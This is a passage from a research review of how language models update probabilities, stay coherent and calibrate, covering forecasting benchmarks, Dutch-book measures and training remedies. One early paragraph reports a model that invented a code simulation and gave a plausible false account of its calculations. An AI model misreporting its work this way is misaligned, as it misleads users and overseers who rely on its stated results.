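The last row is calculated from the percentages above it, with zeros replaced by one in a million, as Filbry and colleagues did. When the model was told not to simulate, it replaced variable attributes with their averages and ruled out two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being right. If an agent used that posterior as its next prior, no later evidence could raise their probability above zero. In this experiment, the model received the original prior and all the results at every step, so it could still recover.

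When it could use code, the model wrote a short program that simulated a million proteins of each kind, and its performance matched the oracle's across the 40 runs. Simulating all four million proteins in words would be infeasible, because at ten tokens per protein it would take 40 million tokens.

Filbry and colleagues attribute the small remaining differences to random sampling, but they may have another cause. The oracle estimates the likelihood of each experiment's result separately and multiplies the estimates. The model's program multiplies the likelihoods of both results for each simulated protein, then averages the products. If a protein keeps the same attributes from one experiment to the next, the program's method is correct.

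The invented simulation could mislead anyone who reads the probabilities, because the model gave a plausible account of how it had calculated them. Gemma-4-31B, by contrast, detected that it had no way to run code and used rough approximations instead. A designer can guard against invented results by checking the log of programs that actually ran.

These results are also relevant to deciding how much of the calculation to do outside the model. BED-LLM, a system by Choudhury and colleagues, uses a language model only to estimate how likely an answer is for a given animal, and does the rest of the probability calculation in ordinary software. Filbry and colleagues found that newer reasoning models identified animals about as well when they did the whole procedure themselves. They compared only correct identifications, so their result doesn't show that the models' probabilities were as good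 as BED-LLM's.

### Separate chats and shared context

Filbry and colleagues also looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts of political, economic and other events. They used ten scenarios for each of three requirements:

- the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 1;
- a narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it;
- two wordings of the same question must get the same probability.

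When the researchers asked each question in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and requirement had violations in more than half of the scenarios. For example, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would, which adds up to 105%. When the researchers asked related questions in the same chat, violations fell to one in 10 scenarios for Gemini and one in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

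The test counts any discrepancy, however small, and the models' answers include some randomness, so a model whose answers varied by a point or two would often fail. But some gaps were much larger. Gemini gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass by a certain date and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%.

When a model answers related questions in the same chat, it can see its first answer and subtract it from 100% to get the probability of the opposite outcome, so its later answers may agree with a poor first one. The shared text works like the stored samples that let a sampling agent answer every question coherently. Filbry and colleagues recommend that agents carry an explicit record of their beliefs from one conversation to the next. This would make their probabilities more coherent, but wouldn't necessarily make them match real outcomes.

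### Does the model expect to change its mind?

A Bayesian agent can't expect its own probability to rise or fall on average. If it did, it should already have changed it. If $p_n$ is the agent's probability for some event after $n$ observations, then for any number $k$ of further observations,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_{n+k}\mid\text{first } n \text{ observations}\,]=p_n.$$

Suppose an agent initially considers every bias of a coin equally likely, then sees one head. It now gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. Another head would raise this to 3/4, and a tail would lower it to 1/2. The expected new probability is $\tfrac23\times\tfrac34+\tfrac13\times\tfrac12=\tfrac23$, the same as the current one. Statisticians call this equality the martingale property.

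Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models with a method that doesn't require knowing their priors. They imagine a company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and asks a model to generate the rest, one after another. The generated results contain no new information about the drug, so on average they shouldn't change the model's prediction for the next patient. If they do, the company's conclusion may depend on the order in which the model generates the patients' results.

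In the simplest test, Falck and colleagues gave models 50 outcomes of a process like tossing a biased coin, then had them generate 25 or 100 more. Most models behaved much like a Bayesian reference model over 25 outcomes, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Departures from the reference model were more common over 100 outcomes. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a version that described patients' symptoms in words.

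Falck and colleagues point out that small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 22% chance of making at least one error over 25 steps and a 63% chance over 100. The models they tested are now old, and none reasoned before answering. The test is also only a minimum requirement, since a model that outputs 50% whatever the evidence would pass.

Part of the problem is that the order of the evidence can affect a language model's answer. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (Filbry et al., 2025) found that models are Bayesian only on average over the possible orders. A user who gives the evidence once, in one order, may therefore get an answer that isn't Bayesian.

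In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to answer the same question many times in a row while it could see its previous answers. Those answers gave it no new information, yet on average its probabilities drifted over about the first five answers before settling. Putting five independently drawn answers in the prompt at the start removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues also trained models not to drift, and report better calibration with no loss of accuracy.

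A steady average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it, as they acknowledge. It also doesn't show that the probability the model settles on is right. If a model starts at 50% and settles at 65%, a designer still needs real outcomes to decide which number to report.

### Training on a Bayesian teacher

A designer can train the model to make better updates directly, instead of using extra compute to reason on every query. Qiu and colleagues did this with flight recommendations. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user and then sees which one the user prefers. The flights differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops, and the assistant has to infer how much the user cares about each.

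In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined two language models, one trained to imitate a Bayesian program's recommendations and the other to predict the user's true choices. The Bayes-trained model matched the Bayesian program's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on true choices. The original model's rate was close to the one-third expected from guessing.

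Training the model on a Bayesian program's recommendations, which are sometimes wrong, works better than training it on the right answers, probably because the user's choice depends on preferences that can't yet be inferred, particularly in the early rounds. The program's recommendations depend only on evidence available to the model, so they are a less noisy training signal.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to read the Bayesian program's beliefs about the users' preferences from each model's internal activity. The beliefs were easier to recover from the Bayes-trained model, with a KL divergence of 0.25 before the last round, compared with 0.40 for the other model.

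The researchers tested whether the models used these beliefs by overwriting them with different ones and checking whether the recommendations changed as they should. The Bayes-trained model scored 77% on this test, and the model trained on true choices scored 52%. The researchers also fed the recovered beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight. This improved on the Bayes-trained model's own recommendations by 2 percentage points and on those of the model trained on true choices by 9. The model trained on true choices had therefore learned more about users than its recommendations reflected.

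These results concern choosing flights, and training a model to imitate recommendations could make the probabilities it reports worse. Suppose the evidence makes three flights 40%, 35% and 25% likely to be the user's favorite, and the program always recommends the first. A model that learns to predict the recommendation should give the first flight nearly 100%. A model that learns from users' true choices should arrive at 40%, 35% and 25% with enough examples, for the same reason that the networks in the previous section learn the correct posterior.

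Tsvilodub and colleagues found both models more decisive than the Bayesian program. But the Bayes-trained model's uncertainty followed the program's more closely (correlation 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the other model), so with this amount of training the cleaner training signal seems to have mattered more. They didn't compare either model's probabilities with how often users chose each flight. A designer who wants the model to report probabilities could train it on the program's full distribution instead of its recommendations.

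### When another step is worth its tokens

A model that reasons before answering needs a rule for when to stop. The value of computation, which Griffiths and colleagues used for mental operations, provides one if we measure it against acting immediately. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024), this value is the expected gain in utility from choosing after the computation instead of before it, minus a penalty for the computation. The agent stops when no available computation has a positive value.

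Suppose a correct yes-or-no answer earns one point and the model currently gives "yes" a 60% probability. If 100 more tokens are equally likely to move this to 90% or 30%, the model will either answer "yes" and be right 90% of the time or answer "no" and be right 70% of the time. Its average accuracy would rise from 60% to 80%, so the tokens are worth 0.2 points before subtracting their cost. If they would instead move the probability to 70% a third of the time and to 55% otherwise, the answer would stay "yes" and the tokens would add no points, though they would improve the expected Brier score of a reported probability by 0.005.

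An agent that looks only one computation ahead can stop thinking too soon, because two computations together may change its answer when neither would alone. *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore treats thinking as a sequence of decisions. Each computation carries a penalty, and the agent earns a reward only when it stops and acts.

De Sabbata and colleagues trained language models with a reward based on this idea. For a question $x$ with correct answer $y$, a chain of reasoning $z$ earns

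$$\ln\pi(y\mid z,x)-\ln\pi(y\mid x)-\gamma\,\ell(z).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability for the correct answer with or without the reasoning, $\ell(z)$ is the number of tokens in $z$, and $\gamma$ is the penalty per token. The model wrote four chains of reasoning for each question, and the researchers trained it on those that scored above the average of the four. They repeated this five times, using questions on science, common sense, mathematics and logic.

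The table compares the result with ordinary step-by-step prompting and with STaR, an earlier method that trains on reasoning chains leading to correct answers, regardless of length. Scores are rescaled accuracies averaged over the four subjects.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Prompting | 34.8% | 262 |
| | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| | Value of computation | 50.1% | 171 |
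| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompting | 56.4% | 254 |
| | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| | Value of computation | 63.5% | 146 |

The new method is at least as accurate as the others and uses fewer tokens, so it is the better choice however accuracy is weighed against tokens. The choice is less clear on a benchmark that the models hadn't trained on. With the new method, the larger model used 28% fewer tokens there than with STaR but scored 36.4% instead of 40.2%, although the margins of error overlap.

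It is also less clear that the models learned to reason longer when it mattered. De Sabbata and colleagues called a question easy if the model could answer it without reasoning. With the new method, the smaller model's reasoning chains were 50% shorter on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% for STaR. For the larger model, the difference was 36% with both methods, so it had learned to write less in general but not to adapt any better to a question's difficulty.

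The researchers set the penalty per token, $\gamma$, to 0.1 to put penalties and benefits on a similar scale, not to reflect the actual burden of computation. If we take the formula literally, raising the correct answer's probability from 25% to 100% is worth 1.39, about the penalty for 14 tokens. The trained models still wrote over 100 because training only compared reasoning chains for the same question, and never compared reasoning with answering directly. A designer could instead base $\gamma$ on actual computing expense and delay, and De Sabbata and colleagues note that the reward for an agent with tools would also need a penalty for using them.

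### Do reasoning models economize by themselves?

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, argue that reasoning models balance the benefits of computation against the resources it uses, even when they aren't penalized for using tokens. They gave DeepSeek and Qwen models 3,000 puzzles in which two of several on-off variables determine an output by a known logical rule. A model could find the pair by testing one pair at a time against all the data, or by going through the data and eliminating pairs that didn't fit. Testing one pair at a time takes little memory, but the number of possible pairs rises from 3 with three variables to 120 with sixteen.

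As the number of variables grew, the models switched from testing pairs to eliminating them. They switched less often, and Qwen hardly at all, when the rule was "exactly one of the two is on" or its opposite. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that such rules let the model eliminate few pairs at a time, so tracking the rest isn't worth the effort.

This explanation isn't quite right. If each variable is on half of the time, one observation eliminates about half of the pairs under the "exactly one" rule, but only 37.5% on average under the "both are on" rule. The difference more likely comes from how much the model has to keep track of. Under the "both" rule, a positive result eliminates every variable that was off, which leaves a short list of variables. Under the "exactly one" rule, the model has to keep a list of pairs. This still fits the idea that the models avoid strategies that take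 a lot of memory, but Hu and colleagues didn't measure how much memory or computation the strategies used. They used another language model to classify the strategies, and it agreed with human labels 86% of the time.

The models also wrote more on harder puzzles, but any step-by-step method would do that. To show that they spend computation well, we would need evidence that they stop at the right point. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, cite a finding that models which commit early to a poor approach seldom recover and lose about 20% in accuracy. They propose that a model should judge a problem's difficulty and choose a strategy before it starts writing, but they haven't tested this.

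The ProteinWorld transcripts suggest that models are bad at stopping. Every model that Filbry and colleagues inspected kept checking its arithmetic for thousands of tokens after reaching the correct posterior, unless something interrupted it. One check is reasonable, since most mistakes were slips in arithmetic. Suppose the first calculation has a 5% chance of containing a slip, and each check catches 80% of the slips that remain. The first check lowers the chance of error by 4 percentage points, the second by 0.8 and the third by 0.16, though each uses about as many tokens. The later checks help even less if the model tends to repeat its own mistakes. Running the arithmetic as code would make most of these later checks unnecessary.

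## Whether the probabilities language models state are coherent and calibrated

In a game with a known prior and likelihood, a designer can compare a language model's probabilities with the exact posterior. Most questions people ask, such as whether a share price will fall tomorrow, have no known posterior to compare against. For these, she can check whether the model's probabilities for related events are consistent and, once the outcomes are known, whether events it gave a 70% probability happened 70% of the time. The results of both checks depend on which of the model's probabilities she uses.

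### Token probabilities, written numbers and actions

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the preceding text. The model can also state a probability by generating text such as "70%". Its actions depend on information in its internal activity, which may not agree with either the phrase's probability or the stated one.

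Dixon (2026), in *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels*, gives the example of a system that sorts patients by urgency. With one prompt, the phrase "urgent review" has a probability of 38% and "immediate escalation" 17%. Rewording the prompt without changing the evidence changes these figures to 20% and 35%. Both phrases mean that the case is urgent, so their probabilities can be added, and the total is 55% with either prompt. However, this total is the probability that the system uses one of these phrases, and the correct posterior in the example is 60%. Converting the total into the posterior requires practice cases with known posteriors.

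Dixon tested this approach in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026). On 200 short market commentaries, phrase probabilities picked the same category as a human-audited reference 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the numbers the same model wrote. In a second experiment, Dixon fitted a conversion for each of two small OpenAI models, using 240 scenarios with exact posteriors. Regions designed to contain the exact posterior 90% of the time contained it in 94 of 100 new scenarios for one model and 90 of 100 for the other. The uncertainty in the phrase probabilities had no correlation with the uncertainty in the exact posterior before the conversion, and a correlation of 0.74 afterwards.

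The conversion mostly still worked after rewording, but putting the evidence before the category definitions moved the result beyond a preset margin in 29% of cases for one model and 19% for the other. A designer would therefore have to keep the prompt's layout fixed and fit a new conversion for each new set of categories.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared three open models' written estimates of an opponent's strategy with estimates read from their internal activity. In one game, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose between two actions, and the model has to infer the fixed probability with which the opponent picks each one. The researchers asked the model for the opponent's strategy and also trained linear formulas to read it from the model's internal activity. The internal readings were more accurate than the written answers in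 four of five such inference tasks across three games.

They then calculated the reward the model would have earned by always choosing the best action given the internal reading. This reward would have been higher than the one from the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play, while acting on the internal reading would have achieved about 97%.

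It is less clear that the model "believed" what the formulas extracted. The opponent's strategy is close to a simple count of past actions, and a linear formula applied directly to the game history did almost as well. Many of the games may also require no belief about the opponent. In Sobotka and colleagues' printed example, one action gives the model a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, and with random payoffs this should happen in about half of games. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't reason in writing first.

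The models' written beliefs were also good enough to support better play than the models achieved. This result is more useful to a designer, who could have the model state its probabilities and let ordinary software choose the action. Putting the internal readings into the prompt changed the models' actions but didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

### Incoherence as a guaranteed profit

Filbry and colleagues counted how often models' forecasts were incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, instead measure how incoherent a set of forecasts is, by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee. Let $p_i$ be the stated probability of event $i$, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if that event happens under outcome $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor stakes $b_i$ on each event, with a negative stake for selling a bet. The measure is

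$$\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le1}\;\min_j\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

The bettor chooses stakes that total at most 1, and we measure the profit under the worst outcome. Standard linear programming software finds the stakes that maximize this profit.

In their example, $z$ is a share's return on the next day, divided by the standard deviation of its recent returns. A model gives a probability of 0.4000 to $z$ falling between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to it falling between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to it falling between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a unit of each of the first two bets and sells a third of a unit of the last one. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the profit is

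$$\frac{0.8167-0.4000-0.3833}{3}=0.0111.$$

This number is also the smallest correction that would make the probabilities coherent, where the size of a correction is the largest change to any one probability. Raising the first two by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 makes them coherent, and changing each by less than that would not. For any set of events, the guaranteed profit equals this smallest correction, so a profit of 0.20 means that at least one stated probability has to change by at least 20 percentage points.

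Andrews and Sarkar used 100 stock-days, each a stock on a particular date. They gave 15 models the stock's previous 60 daily returns and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and the models estimated each event's probability in a separate session. The whole study, including its variations, collected 365,100 answers.

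The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy.

The Brier scores probably fall in a narrow range mainly because little can be known about tomorrow's stock return beyond its distribution. If the scaled returns followed a standard normal distribution, a forecaster who always stated that distribution's probabilities would score about 0.205 on these 14 events, and even the best model can't score much better. Coherence is easier to measure here because it doesn't depend on luck, and a designer can check it before anyone knows the outcomes.

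### What makes answers less coherent

The bettor's profits were larger when questions linked several events. When GPT-OSS-120B also judged combinations of two shares' returns, the profit rose by 0.0024. Some increase is inevitable because adding events gives the bettor more options, so Andrews and Sarkar compared sets with equal numbers of events. Profits were still higher in the sets with more logical links.

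Adding an irrelevant remark from the user to the prompt increased incoherence much more, and the worst remarks raised the profit about tenfold. The two most harmful were that the user felt optimistic and that the user's gut feeling was about 70%. Even a remark about having had coffee increased incoherence.

Anchoring would explain the effect of the 70% remark. Suppose the model would otherwise give an event 40% and its opposite 60%, and the remark moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. The answers become 43% and 61%, which sum to 104%, so the bettor can guarantee a profit of 0.02 per unit staked, ten times GPT-OSS-120B's usual average.

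*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) argues that the way language models learn can make their probabilities incoherent. Suppose a model's training texts are evenly split on a claim, with 80% of the formal texts and 20% of the informal ones asserting it. A model that predicts text perfectly will then give the claim 80% after a formal question and 20% after an informal one. Both answers are correct as predictions about writers, but a user's style isn't evidence about the claim. If the model traded at these probabilities, a bettor could write informally to buy a bet that pays \$1 if the claim is true for 20 cents, then write formally to sell it back for 80 cents, making 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the training objective doesn't compare the two answers.

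How a designer obtains the probabilities also matters. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model with its reasoning turned off. Each of 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. The researchers asked whether each label applied and, separately, whether it didn't. This gave 480 pairs of probabilities, and each pair should sum to 1.

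| Source of the probability | Average gap from 1 | Average sum | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.054 | 1 | 31 |
| Qwen, token probabilities | 0.293 | 0.736 | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen, written numbers | 0.122 | 1.054 | 10 | 47 |

Qwen's two kinds of probability are wrong in opposite directions, so a single figure for its incoherence would be misleading. Jev is the most coherent on pairs but does worse on three labels at once. Its separate probabilities for the three labels add up to 1.14 on average. Exactly one label applies, so these probabilities should average 33%, but they average 38%. Li and colleagues could therefore tell that Jev's answers were miscalibrated without knowing which labels were correct. They advise against treating separate yes-or-no answers as a distribution. When they asked Jev to choose among the three labels in one question, its probabilities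 always summed to 1.

### How calibration and coherence come apart

A model can be calibrated on every question it answers and still be incoherent. Suppose it rains on half of all days. Asked whether it will rain, the model gives a probability of 80% on cloudy days and 20% on clear ones, and both figures are right. Asked whether it will stay dry, it always gives 50%, which is also calibrated. On a cloudy day, its two answers add up to 130%, so a bettor can guarantee a profit of 0.15 per unit staked.

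The agent that assigns rain a 99% probability every day is, by contrast, coherent but badly calibrated. Dragonevskiy found signs of the same fault in Qwen2.5-7B. The model's probabilities for related statements were almost perfectly coherent on many tests, but nearly all were close to 0% or 100%, even for statements about invented things, for which it could have no evidence.

### Confidence in answers that can be checked

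The most common measure of calibration for language models is the expected calibration error. It sorts $N$ answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a large gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which stated a confidence of about 98% on average and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on easy-to-find evidence and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

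A model that was right 82% of the time could remove its calibration error, and lower its Brier score from 0.173 to 0.148, by always stating 82% instead of 98%. But it would then state the same confidence for right and wrong answers, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore also reports how often correct answers receive more confidence than incorrect ones. A lower calibration error doesn't guarantee a better Brier score either, according to *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026).

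Calibration differs considerably between models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, while several did worse than a calibrated guesser. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that most models were badly overconfident about steps in proofs when they stated their highest level of confidence. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with an error of under one percentage point at that level.

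Reasoning generally improves the probabilities that models state. On ConfidenceBench, models were better calibrated when they used more reasoning effort. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual chance of being right for five reasoning models, but only 0.48 for the other models. A model can have a high correlation and still be poorly calibrated, since the correlation would be perfect if the model always overstated its chance of being right by 20 points. In the same paper, overconfidence grew as questions got harder.

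Reasoning can have the opposite effect on token probabilities. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Reasoning made the token probabilities of their answers worse calibrated in most cases, and for one model the calibration error rose from 0.047 to 0.200. But when the researchers instead measured confidence as the share of sampled answers that agreed, reasoning improved calibration in all 16 comparisons.

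The likely reason is that the answer's token probability depends on the reasoning already written. For a question $x$, a chain of reasoning $z$ and an answer $a$, the model's overall probability of giving the answer is

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\sum_z\pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(a\mid z,x).$$

Suppose seven chains out of ten conclude "yes" and three conclude "no". After any one chain, the model may give 99% to the answer it just reached, even though only 70% of the chains reach "yes". Sampling several chains reveals this uncertainty, but ten chains take ten times the computation of one. Even then, the share measures how often the model gives an answer, which can differ from how often that answer is right.

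### Forecasts of real events

ForecastBench tests models on events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have learned the outcomes in training. According to Epoch AI, which tracks the results, the questions come from prediction markets and from databases of, for example, share prices and armed conflicts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems did not differ significantly in accuracy from superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. The p-value for one of these systems, from Cassi AI, was 0.41. This doesn't establish that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate, and the institute noted that the result may change as more questions resolve.

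Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is reasonable, and the institute plans a new human round for autumn 2026. Dominus (2026) points out a different problem in *The Copier Line*: entrants receive the current market price with each market question. By August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten that price, and 442 had done worse than they would have by copying it. A good score on these questions is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do where no market exists.

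AI systems have also done well in open competition. In September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The best systems combine models from several companies with additional data and tools. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind these systems. It also reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they were significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market.

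These rankings measure accuracy, which depends on both calibration and knowledge of the subject. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) gives more direct evidence about calibration. It found that the probabilities models write for future events are overconfident. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies says that the systems are now close to human performance, but are sometimes too confident in their reasoning and sometimes apply probability incorrectly.

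### Rewarding truthful probabilities

One remedy is to train the model with a proper scoring rule. Suppose an event has probability $p$ given everything the model can use, and the model states $q$. Its expected Brier penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2.$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the model states. The second is zero only when $q$ equals $p$, so the model does best by stating the true probability. Training that rewards only correct answers gives no such incentive, because a guess gets the same reward at 55% confidence as at 99%.

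The designer has to be careful when the model chooses both the answer and the confidence. If she rewards it only for a low Brier penalty, it can give an answer that is certainly wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. She can prevent this by adding one point for a correct answer. With truthful confidence, the expected reward is then

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2,$$

which is largest for the answer most likely to be right.

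*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model with a reward that favors justified confidence and penalizes confident mistakes. The rate of confident errors fell by more than a factor of ten, and reasoning was no less accurate. The paper reports that the trained model also separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly, which it could not have done by simply never being confident. It suggests that the model already had a usable internal signal of uncertainty and that training mainly improved how the model expressed it.

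### Correcting and averaging the answers

A designer who can't retrain a model can correct its probabilities using past outcomes. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from stated probabilities to observed frequencies, and isotonic regression fits a curve of any shape that never decreases. Both take very little computation, but they need a record of similar questions. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* improved on both by also learning from human forecasts. Its method lowered the Brier score of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, from 0.146 to 0.125. The human forecasts scored 0.061, so most of the gap between the model and the humans remained.

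Recalibration alone can't explain all of that improvement. For a random pair of events, one that happened and one that didn't, the chance that the first had received the higher probability rose from 72.3% to 74.2%. Recalibrating with a curve that only ever rises would have left this figure unchanged, because it keeps all forecasts in the same order.

Correcting events one at a time can also make coherent forecasts incoherent. Suppose a model gives the home team a 60% chance of winning every football match. There are two equally common kinds of match, and home teams win 50% of the first kind and 40% of the second. A designer who looks only at the stated numbers will find that "60%" events happen 45% of the time, and will correct them all to 45%.

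| | Home win | Draw | Away win | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind, stated | 60% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| First kind, actual | 50% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| First kind, corrected | 45% | 25% | 25% | 95% |
| Second kind, stated | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Second kind, actual | 40% | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Second kind, corrected | 45% | 40% | 20% | 105% |

Every corrected number is calibrated, but neither set adds up to 100%. Dividing each set by its total restores coherence and changes the chances of a home win to 47% and 43%. These are closer to the actual 50% and 40%, but no longer exactly calibrated. The designer can get both coherence and calibration by correcting each set as a whole, if she has enough past matches to tell the two kinds apart.

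Restoring coherence in the right way always improves the Brier score. Let $q$ be a set of stated probabilities, $q'$ the nearest coherent set, and $w$ the outcomes coded as 0 or 1. Dragonevskiy extends a known result, which for ordinary coherence is

$$\|q'-w\|^2\le\|q-w\|^2-\|q-q'\|^2,$$

where the double bars denote ordinary straight-line distance. If an agent gives 70% to rain and 40% to no rain, the nearest coherent pair is 65% and 35%. The total squared error falls by 0.005 whether or not it rains. The improvement is guaranteed but small, and it leaves the agent overconfident if it was overconfident about rain to begin with.

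Averaging repeated answers also can't worsen the Brier score on average. If $\bar q$ is the mean of $m$ answers and $y$ is the outcome, then

$$(\bar q-y)^2=\frac1m\sum_i(q_i-y)^2-\frac1m\sum_i(q_i-\bar q)^2.$$

The average answer is better than the typical single answer by exactly the variance of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, that variance was tiny because 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions, so averaging took five times the computation and improved coherence only modestly. Asking about all 14 events in a single query required far fewer queries and reduced incoherence almost to the level of rounding error. This agrees with the previous section, where a shared chat had an advantage over separate ones.

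### Training against Dutch books

Dragonevskiy's more ambitious remedy is to penalize a model during training for the profit a bettor could make from its probabilities. The bettor can profit when the probabilities of a statement and its negation don't sum to 1, or when the same statement gets different probabilities in two question formats. The tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model by current standards.

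In the first experiment, the penalty almost eliminated the incoherence between the probabilities of statements and their negations, but half of the training runs went wrong. Some models moved towards giving every statement a probability of 50%, and others settled on extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth. Both patterns avoid losing money to the bettor without requiring any knowledge of the facts. Dragonevskiy then added a Brier penalty on facts with known answers. The table shows the bettor's guaranteed profit per unit staked.

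| Training | Statement and negation (median) | Two question formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Correct answers only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Correct answers and Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Correct answers, Brier penalty and betting penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The Brier penalty alone reduced the conflict between statements and their negations, because the model learned the right answer to both. It didn't reduce the disagreement between formats, which fell only with the betting penalty. The model trained with both penalties judged 84.8% of new facts correctly, compared with 83.2% for training on correct answers only, so the added coherence didn't reduce accuracy.

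The method was less reliable on a model with 7 billion parameters. Incoherence between statements and their negations disappeared, but one of four runs fell to near-chance accuracy on facts, and coherence between formats improved by slightly less than the target set in advance. The settings that worked for the small model evidently need adjusting for larger ones, and Dragonevskiy didn't test any models close in size to those people now use for forecasting.
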